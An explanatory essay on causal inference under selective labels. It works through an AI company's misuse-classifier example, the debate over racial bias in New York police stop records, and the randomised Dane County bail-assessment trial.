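# Estimating the effect of an AI deployment policy when harms are recorded only for flagged cases

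## Harms recorded only for the cases a system reaches

An AI deployment policy is the rule by which an organisation decides which cases to flag, who reviews them and what happens to them afterwards. Organisations often change these rules, for example by installing a new safety classifier or requiring a person to look at certain requests, and want to know whether the change reduced harm. This is hard to determine because they usually learn whether a case was harmful only by examining it, and a new policy tends to change which cases they examine.

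Suppose a company runs a chat assistant. A classifier, here a small model that scores each request for signs of misuse, sends suspicious requests to human reviewers, who confirm or dismiss them. After the company replaces the classifier, the number of harmful requests the reviewers confirm rises from 200 a week to 400.

That doubling has at least three possible causes. Users may have sent twice as many harmful requests, 2,000 instead of 1,000, with each classifier catching one in five. Or users may have behaved as before, and the new classifier catches two in five. Or the new classifier may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but have a lower threshold, so it flags many more requests and reviewers find more harm among them. The count of confirmed harms is 400 in all three cases, but users' behavior got worse only in the first.

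The company also knows how many requests it flagged, which helps a little. Flagging more broadly usually catches more harmless requests, so the share of flags that reviewers confirm should fall. But if weekly flags rise from 1,000 with 200 confirmed to 1,200 with 400 confirmed, the extra 200 confirmed cases could be new harm or harm that was already occurring but went unflagged, and the company can't tell which from the flags alone.

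The share of flags that are confirmed can also rise without any increase in harm. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new tool would flag 48% fewer than the existing one and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. By that estimate, a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse, even though the uploaded images were the same.

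The harms a company finds also depend on how well its detector works for different kinds of cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, reviewed the test results that OpenAI published with the classifier. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If a company received 1,000 abusive images from each group, it would log about 613 of those tagged as Black and at least 845 from each of the other groups, and the detector would account for the whole difference.

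Reporting rules can have a similar effect on a national scale. Online platforms in the United States report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 323% more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024, and connects the rise with a new law, the REPORT Act, that made such reports mandatory for the first time. Some of the increase may be real growth in trafficking, but how much can't be determined from the reports alone.

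### The same week, run twice

To know whether the new classifier helped, the company would have to run the same week twice with the same users, once under each policy. Statisticians handle this with *potential outcomes*, which are what would happen to a case under a given policy, whether or not that policy applied to it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives the example of a small lender. Every applicant either would or would not repay if approved, including those the loan officer turned away. Similarly, each harmful request to the assistant has two potential outcomes, one for whether it would be stopped under the old classifier and one for whether it would be stopped under the new one.

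Using the notation normally means assuming that one case's outcome does not depend on the policy applied to other cases. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*. A realistic example is a user who is blocked four times and rewords the request until the fifth attempt gets through.

The *focus population* is every case of the kind the policy exists to help or stop, reached or not. Here it is the 1,000 harmful requests, including the 800 that no reviewer saw under the old classifier. If users send 100,000 requests a week in all, the *prevalence* of harm is 1%. The *total effect* is the difference the policy makes to outcomes by every route, including the change in which cases reviewers reach. Write H = 1 for a harmful request, and S(new) and S(old) for whether each policy would stop it. Then:

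total effect = P(S(new) = 1 | H = 1) − P(S(old) = 1 | H = 1)

Nakato, Litunya and colleagues (2025), in *A causal framework for evaluating the total effect of strategies*, define the equivalent quantity for health programmes in which people must come in for screening before they can be offered treatment. Their definition compares two strategies as they would really run, with some people left unscreened. That seems the right target for the company too, since it will never review all 100,000 requests.

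*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat the installation of predictive systems in general as a policy change, because it changes what people decide and so what happens to those they decide about. Accuracy on old data is therefore a poor guide to the results. One of the paper's examples is a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis. In outside tests, it raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, a figure that nobody could have calculated from the alerts alone.

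### Selective labels

Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the name in 2017. According to D'Amour, they proposed comparing decision rules on two observable rates: how often a rule lets a case through, which makes its outcome visible, and how often letting a case through ends badly.

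In lending, a refused applicant has no repayment to record. The assistant's case is slightly different, because an unflagged request was either harmful or not, even if nobody recorded which. The company can therefore go back and check.

An analyst who studies only the *reached cases*, the ones that were flagged and examined, estimates a different quantity from the one they want. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses Y for the true outcome, X for the recorded features and D = 1 for a human decision that reveals the outcome. The analyst wants P(Y | X) but gets P(Y | X, D = 1). For the company, the second quantity is the chance that a request with features X is harmful, given that the classifier found it suspicious.

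A common shortcut is to count unexamined cases as harmless. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe this in hospital data, where researchers often record untested patients as not having the disease. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so this shortcut makes women look healthier than they are.

A less crude approach is to assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that reached and unreached cases with the same recorded features are harmful equally often. Suppose users send 2,000 requests about chemistry, and reviewers examine 100 of them and confirm that 10 are harmful. If the company has recorded only the topic, the assumption implies that a tenth of all 2,000 requests, or 200, are harmful. The shortcut of counting only confirmed harms gives 10. If the classifier that picked the 100 requests is any good, they are harmful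 more often than the rest, so the true number lies between 10 and 200.

The analyst also needs *positivity*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being reached. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this rarely holds under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to dismiss never get a label. In New Hampshire, a judge may be unable to release a defendant arrested for murder, so there may be no data on how such defendants would behave if released. At Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, staff decide which calls to investigate, so if every worker screens out a certain kind of call, no outcomes are recorded for it. Even Chang and Wiens's method, which was built for biased testing, provides no information about patients who have no chance of being tested.

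Missing at random and positivity are hard to satisfy together when a classifier flags requests at a fixed threshold. If the analyst includes the classifier's score among the recorded features, missing at random is easy to believe, because only the score decided which requests were flagged. But positivity fails, because no request below the threshold could be reviewed. If the analyst leaves the score out, positivity may hold, but missing at random fails, because flagged requests are worse than unflagged ones on the same topic and the remaining features don't explain the difference. Chang and Wiens note a version of this problem in medicine, where doctors order a test only for patients with the requisite symptoms. The simplest solution is a *random audit*, in which reviewers also examine a random sample of unflagged requests.

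### Why comparing reached cases hides the effect

The policy changes which requests reviewers reach. Reach determines whether the company records a request's true status, and it also affects the outcome, because reviewers can stop only what they see. Estimating the policy's effect therefore involves more than the familiar problem of filling in missing outcomes. The policy usually also affects the outcome directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour along with the new classifier. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT will warn users who look for abusive material, remove the conversation and pause their access for 24 hours. Harm could fall because the company detects more of it, or because it treats what it detects differently.

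A *mediator* is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. In Nakato and colleagues' setting, the standard corrections for missing data fail because screening is a mediator and also determines who has data.

Suppose both policies face the same 1,000 harmful requests, and reviewers stop the harm in 80% of the harmful requests they see, whichever classifier flagged them. The old policy reaches 200 and stops 160, while the new one reaches 400 and stops 320. The share of all harmful requests stopped rises from 16% to 32%, so the total effect is 16 percentage points. Among reached requests, however, the share stopped is 80% under both policies. This comparison shows no difference because it holds reach fixed, and the new classifier's entire benefit comes from reaching more requests.

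Controlling for reached status in a regression does not help. The regression then compares reached requests with other reached requests (80% against 80%) and unreached requests with other unreached requests (0% against 0%), and averages the two differences, which are both zero.

The estimated effect can even be negative when the new policy stops more harm. Suppose the 200 additional requests are subtler, and reviewers stop the harm in only 60% of them. The new policy stops 280 harms where the old one stopped 160, but the success rate among reached cases falls from 80% to 70%, and a manager who relied on that rate would go back to the old classifier.

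Nakato and colleagues produced both errors in simulated trials, where they had set the true effect themselves. The better strategy raised the share of at-risk people who started a preventive drug by 4.28 percentage points. Analysing only the people who had been screened, with adjustment for their characteristics, gave an average estimate between 0.73 and 0.89 points. Analysing only those whom screening had found to be at risk, without adjustment, gave about −1.7 points, which made a helpful strategy look harmful. This happened because the old strategy mostly drew in people who were very likely to take the drug, while the new one drew in more people who were less likely to take it. Adjusting for characteristics corrected the sign, but the estimate was still only about 1.6 points because it left out the benefit of reaching more people.

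Adding clusters (groups such as clinics or villages, each of which receives one strategy) made the wrong-signed analysis more misleading. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 62.5% of the time with 20 clusters but 13.5% of the time with 70, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The sizes of these errors depend on the values the researchers chose for the simulation, but the bias would appear whenever part of a strategy's effect comes through reach.

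### Harms found, harms stopped, harms done

People who report on safety systems often slide between three quantities. *Harms found* are the harmful cases that reviewers confirm. *Harms stopped* are those that would have happened without the policy's intervention. *Harms done* are the ones that happened anyway, seen or unseen. The company's figures, with the 80% success rate, look like this under two of the explanations for its 400 confirmed requests:

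| | Old classifier | New classifier catches more | New classifier no better, twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harms found | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Harms stopped | 160 | 320 | 320 |
| Harms done | 840 | 680 | 1,680 |

The last two columns agree on harms found and on harms stopped, and differ by 1,000 on harms done.

Meta publishes separate measures that roughly match these distinctions. *Content actioned* counts the posts, photos, accounts and other items that the company acted against. Meta cautions against treating this count as a sign of how well it finds violations or how much damage they do. *Precision* is the share of that content that broke the rules, so missed content does not affect it. *Prevalence* comes closest to measuring harms done. It is the estimated percentage of all views on Facebook or Instagram that were views of violating content,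 including content that Meta never caught. (Prevalence in the statistical sense above is a share of cases, not views.) Using Meta's measure as a measure of harm relies on the debatable assumption that harm grows in proportion to views.

Even harms that are found can be hard to count accurately. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content, and the same piece can appear in several reports. A reviewer's verdict can also be wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of measurement error from selective labels, and both from the effect a decision can have on the outcome itself. Harms that are stopped are the hardest to count, because a harm that did not happen leaves nothing to confirm. For example, a user who gives up after reading a warning may never be counted.

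Two statistical methods can account for the change in reach. Two-stage targeted minimum loss-based estimation, or two-stage TMLE, estimates the total effect in the whole focus population. It corrects for unexamined cases within each cluster and then compares clusters under different policies. Nakato and colleagues call its target a *counterfactual strata effect*, an effect in a group whose membership is partly unobserved or may change with the policy, as it would if warnings led some users to stop sending harmful requests. Principal stratification estimates the effect within a *principal stratum*, a group of cases defined by whether each would be reached under one policy and under the other. If the new classifier still catches the 200 harmful requests that the old one caught, those requests form one stratum, and the effect among them is zero. The 200 requests that only the new classifier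 reaches form another stratum, and the whole benefit occurs there.

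## Police stops: defining effects by who would be stopped

New York City's records of pedestrian stops have the same gap as the chat company's logs. Officers fill in a form only when they stop someone, so the records omit people they noticed but didn't stop. Researchers have used these records to study whether officers use force more readily against Black and Hispanic civilians than against white ones. A civilian's race corresponds to the company's choice of classifier because it can affect both whom officers stop, and therefore which encounters are recorded, and what officers do after the stop.

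Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) began a long dispute when they argued, in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, that comparisons among recorded stops understate racial bias in the use of force and can hide it entirely. Suppose officers stop white people only when they see a serious crime such as an assault, but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing. The white people in the records will be more dangerous on average, and officers will use force on a larger share of them, so an analyst who sees only the stops would conclude that the police are biased against white people.

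Knox and colleagues' main example was a prominent 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, which used about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. Fryer controlled for precinct, time of day, the civilian's behaviour and many other factors. Knox and colleagues proved that if officers discriminate in whom they stop, the estimate stays biased even when controls make the circumstances of minority and white encounters fully comparable, because the data include only people who were stopped, and race affected who was stopped.

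An encounter here is any instance of an officer seeing a civilian. The effect of race is how the outcome would differ if a person of another race were in the same place at the same time, doing the same thing. This definition leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to Black neighbourhoods.

### Four kinds of encounter

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced *principal stratification* in 2002 for studies in which a treatment changes an intermediate variable that the analyst wants to hold fixed. The analyst groups cases by the pair of values the variable would take, one under each treatment, rather than by the value it took. The treatment a case gets doesn't change its group, so the analyst can compare treatments fairly within a group, just as within an age group.

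For police stops, write M(minority) = 1 if the officer would stop a minority civilian in a given encounter, and M(white) = 1 if the officer would stop a white one. The two values define four strata. The table adds invented numbers for a city in which each racial group has 1,000 encounters:

| Stratum | M(minority) | M(white) | Encounters per group | Uses of force, minority | Uses of force, white |
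|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stopped | 1 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Stopped only if minority | 1 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Stopped only if white | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never stopped | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

In encounters where officers would stop a civilian regardless of race, they use force on 20% of minority civilians and 15% of white civilians. Over all 1,000 encounters per group, the rates are 2.5% and 1.5%. But the records would contain 200 minority stops with 25 uses of force (12.5%) and 100 white stops with 15 uses of force (15%), so officers would seem to use force less often on minority civilians.

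The recorded comparison has the wrong sign because half of the minority stops are minor encounters in which officers would not have stopped a white person. Officers seldom use force in these encounters, which lowers the average use of force in minority stops. Nakato and colleagues' simulated health trials had the same problem.

Minority civilians suffer ten more uses of force than white civilians in this city. Five of the ten happen in encounters where officers would have stopped the civilian regardless of race, and five happen in stops made because of race. The comparison within the always-stopped stratum includes only the first five, while the total effect of 1 percentage point includes all ten.

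### Monotonicity, principal ignorability and bounds

Real records don't show which stratum an encounter belongs to. A recorded stop of a minority civilian could be an always-stop or one that happened only because of race, so an analyst needs assumptions to tell the two apart.

*Monotonicity* here means that officers never stop someone only because the person is white. Every recorded white stop is then an always-stop, while the minority stops are a mixture of always-stops and stops made only because the person is a minority. Without this assumption, the 200 minority stops could be 60 always-stops and 140 made only because the person is a minority, and the 100 white stops could be 60 always-stops and 40 made only because the person is white. Monotonicity would fail if officers stopped white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods because they suspected them of coming to buy drugs. Knox and colleagues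 think such cases are rare, and their results changed little when they dropped all stops for suspected drug deals.

*Principal ignorability* means that cases with the same recorded features have the same expected outcome, whichever stratum they belong to. For police stops, it requires officers to use force equally often in always-stops and race-caused stops with the same recorded features. Knox and colleagues call their version "mediator ignorability" and find it highly implausible, because an officer who feels threatened is more likely both to stop someone and to use force, and the forms don't reliably record whether the officer felt threatened. In the invented city, both kinds of minority stop would have a force rate of 12.5% under this assumption, but the true rates are 20% and 5%. The estimated effect among always-stops would be −2.5 points, the same incorrect estimate as before.

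Without principal ignorability, an analyst can calculate *bounds*, the smallest and largest effects that fit the records. Suppose the analyst knows that race caused half of the minority stops, and assumes only that force is at least as common in always-stops as in race-caused ones. If the 25 uses of force were spread evenly, the always-stops would have a force rate of 12.5%. If all 25 happened in always-stops, the rate would be 25%. The white rate is 15%, so the effect among always-stops is between −2.5 and +10 points. The true effect, +5 points, is within these bounds, but they are too wide to show whether officers use force more or less often against minority civilians.

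The same information says more about other groups. Averaged over all 300 recorded stops, the effect must be between 2.5 and 6.7 points. For the 200 minority stops it is exactly 5. Officers used force in 25 of them. Had the civilians been white, half of the stops would not have happened, and the other half would have led to force 15% of the time, or 15 times. The difference is 10 uses of force in 200 stops. In symbols, let ρ be the share of minority stops that race caused, and f the rate of force among recorded stops:

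effect among minority stops = f(minority) − (1 − ρ) × f(white)

The calculation never requires deciding which individual stops race caused. It does require ρ.

### The New York estimates

Stop records alone barely narrow down ρ, since they are consistent with any value from 0 to just under 1. Knox and colleagues took its value from two earlier studies of the New York data. One, by Andrew Gelman and co-authors, compared stops with the previous year's arrests in each racial group. Knox and colleagues calculated that this comparison left 32% of stops of Black civilians unexplained. The other, by Sharad Goel and co-authors, found that 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people turned up evidence of the suspected crime. To account for that gap, race-caused stops would have to make up 34% of stops of Black people even if they never turned up evidence. The two figures are close,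 though both rest on data that the police produced. Knox and colleagues think 32% is probably too low, because arrests may reflect discrimination too.

With the lower figures from Gelman's study (32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic ones), the estimates rise several-fold:

| Force attributed to race, Black and Hispanic civilians, 2003–2013 | Assuming no bias in stops | Corrected for bias in stops |
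|---|---|---|
| Any force | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Handcuffing | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Share of all 779,894 uses of force on these groups | 10% | 39% |

These are point estimates for minority stops, from the formula above, but only bounds are available for all recorded stops together. The conventional estimate is that a civilian being Black rather than white adds 3.9 handcuffings per 1,000 stops, while the corrected estimate is at least 15.5. For pushing Hispanic civilians against a wall, the conventional estimate is 2.4 per 1,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the corrected lower bound is 22. An *Erratum* (2020) replaced the 26 in the article's text with this lower bound. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, also reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in their table of bounds for Black civilians, which slightly changed the numbers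 but not the conclusions.

The published bounds are narrow because ρ is fixed in advance and white stops, the source of the remaining uncertainty, are a small share of the total. For any use of force against Black civilians, the bounds run from about 87 to 97 extra uses per 1,000 stops, compared with 23 by the conventional method. A reader who doubts the value of ρ should be much less certain than the bounds suggest.

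Counting everyone whom officers encountered would remove the need for ρ. Knox and colleagues show that the total effect could then be calculated by multiplying each group's force rate by its stop rate and taking the difference. In the invented city, this is 12.5% × 20% − 15% × 10%, or 1 percentage point. They suggest using highway cameras to record passing cars and matching number plates to stop records. The chat company already has equivalent data, because it logs the requests it doesn't flag. It still doesn't know which of those requests are harmful, but methods for counterfactual strata effects address that problem.

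### When recorded cases are enough

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that studying only recorded cases is often legitimate. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to press charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so the prosecutor's perception of race can't have influenced who was arrested. An analyst can therefore ask whether the same arrested people would have faced different charging decisions if the report had given another race.

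The estimate requires *subset ignorability*, which means that among arrested people with the same recorded features, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide for either perceived race. This holds if the analyst has everything that influenced the prosecutor. The estimate also requires overlap, which means that cases with the same recorded features must include people of both races. In simulations with biased arrests, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time when the analyst had the officer's report, and 1% to 30% of the time when the analyst didn't.

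Gaebler and colleagues examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment, the charging rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white arrestees, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.2. The researchers conclude that race had a limited effect on charging. However, they calculate that an omitted factor could hide an effect of more than 13 points if it were as predictive as everything they had recorded except the alleged offence.

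Even a perfect estimate of this kind leaves out any effect of the arrests themselves. Prosecutors in the county charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly equal rates, yet 62% of those they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the population. An AI company could use the same approach to check whether its human reviewers treat the cases they receive fairly. It would be the wrong way to evaluate a new classifier, because a classifier mainly affects which cases the reviewers receive.

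Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that subset ignorability holds only by coincidence. For this condition to hold when officers stop minority civilians for jaywalking but white civilians only for assault, the two groups of stopped people would have to be exactly alike in their potential for police violence. An online note, *collider independence*, confirms that Gaebler and colleagues found a case in which officers discriminate in stops and the recorded comparison is still right, but agrees that such cases are "knife edge" in one sense. Another note on the same site, *bias both ways*, describes the condition as a border between cases where the recorded comparison understates discrimination and cases where it can overstate one type of discrimination while understating another even more severely.

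Better records would only partly help in the invented city. If the forms described how serious each encounter was, an analyst could compare always-stops with each other and estimate the effect correctly for that group. But there would be no comparable stops of white people for the race-caused stops, so overlap would fail. The chat company has the same problem with a classifier that flags at a fixed threshold.

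The two sides disagree less about the original question than their exchange suggests. Gaebler and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to police use of force, because a single officer makes both decisions and it is difficult to imagine changing the civilian's perceived race between them. Their argument works well for a prosecutor with a case file, but I doubt anyone could assemble an equivalent file for a street encounter.

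### A risk ratio that needs fewer assumptions

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, estimate the total effect as a ratio: the chance that an encounter leads to force if the civilian is Black, divided by the chance if the civilian is white. They show that

risk ratio = (ratio of force rates among stops) × (minority-to-white odds among stops) ÷ (minority-to-white odds among encounters)

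In the invented city, the ratio of force rates is 12.5 ÷ 15, or 0.83. Officers stop two minority civilians for every white one but encounter equal numbers, so the risk ratio is 0.83 × 2 ÷ 1, or 1.67, which matches the ratio of 2.5% to 1.5%. The method requires the racial mix of encounters but not their total number, and it doesn't require monotonicity or ρ.

Nobody has recorded that mix in New York, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with surveys. Among recorded stops, the risk of force was 1.29 times as high for Black civilians as for white ones. The corrected ratio was 13.6 using a population survey of the metropolitan area and 32.3 using a national survey about contact with the police. The correction is large either way, but the result depends too much on the choice of survey to be precise. Surveys of residents also miss visitors, which is a problem in places like the Central Park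 precinct, where only 25 residents were recorded. The researchers also did not adjust for what civilians were doing, which they say may have inflated the ratios.

*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (Huang, Beck and Antonelli, 2024) replaced the count of residents with mobile phone data on where people spend their time. This changed the estimates drastically, but they still showed substantial discrimination.

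### Relaxing the assumptions in turn

All these estimates of the total effect assume that encounters with the same recorded circumstances are equally likely to involve a minority civilian. That would be false if the officers quickest to use force also patrol the blocks where more minority people live. Minority civilians would then suffer more force even if each officer treated everyone alike.

Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) relax this assumption together with the assumption of no bias in stops in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*. They first choose a level of bias in stops and add back the encounters with white civilians that this bias would have kept out of the records, counting each as involving no force. In the invented city, adding the 100 missing encounters lowers the rate of force against white civilians from 15% to 7.5% and changes the difference between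 the groups from −2.5 to +5 percentage points. They then let the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian vary by up to a factor Γ (gamma) between encounters in the same circumstances, and test whether the evidence of discrimination holds in the worst case. They must add the missing encounters first because the test depends on how many encounters there are.

They applied the method to New York stops of males aged 17 to 26, comparing encounters on the same police beat where the records allowed. Assuming no bias in stops, the evidence lost statistical significance at a Γ of about 1.06. With ρ at 0.34, it remained significant until Γ reached 1.33. Limiting Γ to values that each area's racial make-up allowed raised this threshold only to about 1.37. At that value, if one encounter has a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian, another in the same circumstances could have a 58%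 chance. Differences of that size seem quite possible, and 77% of the encounters were in areas racially mixed enough for them to occur.

Allowing for bias in stops therefore makes the case for discrimination stronger, but still fragile. Leavitt and colleagues warn against reading this fragility as evidence that officers don't discriminate, since most of the effects still compatible with the data are positive. The New York studies make a good case that analyses of recorded stops can badly understate the effect of race, but they don't establish how large the effect is. A company can avoid this particular weakness by choosing at random which classifier policy applies to each request.

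### Are principal strata the right groups to study?

Some critics also accept the mathematics of principal stratification but question its use. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal diagrams, asked in a 2011 paper whether it was a goal or a tool. Marshall Joffe, a biostatistician who later worked on the risk-ratio analysis, raised related objections the same year.

One objection is that nobody can observe which stratum an encounter belongs to. A police chief can't write a rule for always-stopped encounters, because no officer knows for certain what they would have done if the civilian had been of another race. An encounter's stratum also depends on the officer. In Leavitt and colleagues' account, the same behaviour can lead one officer to stop anybody and another to stop only minority civilians.

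Critics also object that the always-reached group may not be the one a policymaker cares about. In the invented city, it excludes everyone officers stopped because of race. For the chat company, it excludes every request where the new classifier helps.

Averaging over all recorded cases instead can be misleading. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, officers are biased against minority civilians in both stops and force, yet the average effect among recorded stops indicates bias against white civilians. In 6% of encounters, officers would stop the civilian only if that person were a minority, and in 5% only if the person were white. But 99% of the people they meet are white, so nearly all the recorded stops that depended on race are of white people. Monotonicity would rule this example out.

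Defenders reply that some effects are defined only within a stratum. Suppose a trial compares two treatments for a deadly disease by measuring patients' quality of life after a year. Patients who have died have no quality of life to measure, and comparing survivors can make the better treatment look worse if it keeps sicker patients alive. Only patients who would survive under either treatment have two values to compare, so the effect on quality of life is defined only for them.

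This defence does not apply to police use of force because, as Knox and colleagues point out, a person whom officers don't stop still has a well-defined outcome, which is that officers used no force. Likewise, an unflagged harmful request has an outcome, because the harm goes ahead. The defence would apply if the company wanted to know whether the new classifier's explanations help reviewers reach a verdict faster. A request that reviewers never see has no time to verdict, so the comparison makes sense only for requests that both classifiers would flag.

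Strata can also be a step towards finding some other quantity. Knox and colleagues used them to work out the direction of the bias without identifying any particular stop as caused by race. Researchers studying bail also sort defendants into strata by how they would behave under each possible decision.

Software removes part of the membership problem because the company can run both classifiers on every logged request and see which requests each would flag. Researchers can't do the same with police officers. The comparison covers only the requests users actually sent, and some users would have worded theirs differently under the other policy. The company also still needs a random audit to estimate how much harm is in the requests that neither classifier flags.

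## The Dane County bail trial: comparing decisions when some outcomes are never seen

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial that randomly assigned whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment at a first hearing. The judge saw it in about half of the hearings and decided the rest without it. The New York studies could not assign a civilian's race at random, so they had to rely on assumptions about which encounters were comparable.

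At a first hearing, the judge sets the terms on which an arrested person can go free before trial. A *signature bond* requires only a signed promise to return to court, while *cash bail* requires a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula uses the scores to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can ignore the recommendation. The policy under evaluation is showing the PSA to the judge.

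The court has a selective labels problem because it learns how people behave on a signature bond only when the judge grants one. Some people pay their bail and go free, but they have money at stake, so they may behave differently than they would have on a signature bond.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors didn't know the upcoming numbers, so they couldn't steer cases into one group. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, 948 with the PSA and 943 without, using one hearing per person and a year of follow-up.

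The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, or 74.4% with the PSA and 74.8% without. These similar rates don't show whether the advice helped, since the judge could have released the same number of people with the PSA but chosen them better.

### Sorting arrestees by how they would behave

The police studies used principal strata to sort encounters by whether an officer would make a stop. Imai and colleagues instead sort arrestees by how they would behave under each of the judge's decisions, and then estimate the PSA's effect on the decisions. In the simplest version the judge either releases or detains a person, which gives three strata:

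| Stratum | New crime if released? | New crime if detained? | What useful advice would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Lead to more releases |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Lead to more detentions |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | Depends on the costs of detention |

A fourth stratum would contain people who commit a crime only if the judge detains them. The researchers rule it out by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a stricter decision never causes a crime. They note that this assumption could fail if the strain of raising bail money pushed someone into crime. In their full analysis, they use three levels of decision (signature bond, bail under $1,000 and higher bail) and sort people by the lowest level that would prevent a crime.

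Randomisation and monotonicity are enough to estimate the direction of the effect in each stratum, provided the PSA influences arrestees only through the judge's decision. Without the PSA, 264 of 943 people (28.0%) committed a new crime, compared with 259 of 948 (27.3%) with it. Under these assumptions, crime can fall only if the judge detains more of the preventable group, so the estimated effect on detention in that group is positive, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The size of the effect depends on how many people are in the preventable group. If all cash bail counts as detention, the trial's counts are consistent with that group being anywhere from under 1% to 41% of arrestees.

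To estimate the size of the effect, Imai and colleagues add a version of the missing-at-random assumption. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features and the same PSA status (shown or not shown), the judge's decision is unrelated to how those people would behave. Suppose 40% of released people with a certain record commit a new crime, and 10% of detained people with the same record do. Then 10% of people with that record are risky, 30% are preventable and 60% are safe. The analyst estimates the effect on preventable cases by comparing the judge's decisions with and without the PSA, giving more weight to people whose records make them likely to be preventable.

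The assumption is doubtful here because the judge also read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area. The researchers' data included none of this, so they also checked how the results would change if unrecorded facts influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour.

The researchers found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on arrestees' behaviour. Some evidence suggested that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards risky men, which would widen an existing gender gap. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. Only 400 of the 1,891 arrestees were women, so the gender result needs confirmation from the full trial.

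### The unknown total cancels

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a slightly updated version of the data without assuming monotonicity or missing at random. It considers only how each person would behave on a signature bond, which leaves two kinds of error the judge can make. A *false negative*, or missed risk, is a signature bond for someone who then reoffends, meaning here that police arrest them for a new crime. A *false positive*, or needless bail, is cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond.

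The court can count missed risks directly. It can't count needless bail, because nobody sees how people given bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But everyone who would have obeyed the law either got a signature bond or got needless bail, so

needless bail = all law-abiding people − law-abiding people released

where "released" means given a signature bond. The first number on the right is unknown. Because the researchers assigned the PSA at random, however, it is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Call it L, per 1,000 cases. Then:

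change in needless bail = (L − released with PSA) − (L − released without PSA) = released without PSA − released with PSA

where both counts include only law-abiding people. L has dropped out. (One line of the published derivation has the sign reversed, but the theorem that follows it is correct.)

Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| Per 1,000 cases | Without PSA | With PSA | Change |
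|---|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended (missed risks) | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| Needless bail if L is 600 | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Needless bail if L is 800 | 240 | 210 | −30 |

Per 1,000 cases, missed risks fall by 10 and needless bail falls by 30, so the judge makes 40 fewer errors. This holds for any possible value of L.

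The number of errors in each group remains unknown. L must be at least 590, since that many people obeyed the law after release in the PSA group, and at most 860, since 140 people reoffended in the other group. Without the PSA, the judge therefore makes between 170 and 440 errors, so the improvement of 40 could be a reduction of anywhere from 9% to 24%. Between 10% and 100% of the 300 bail decisions could have been needless.

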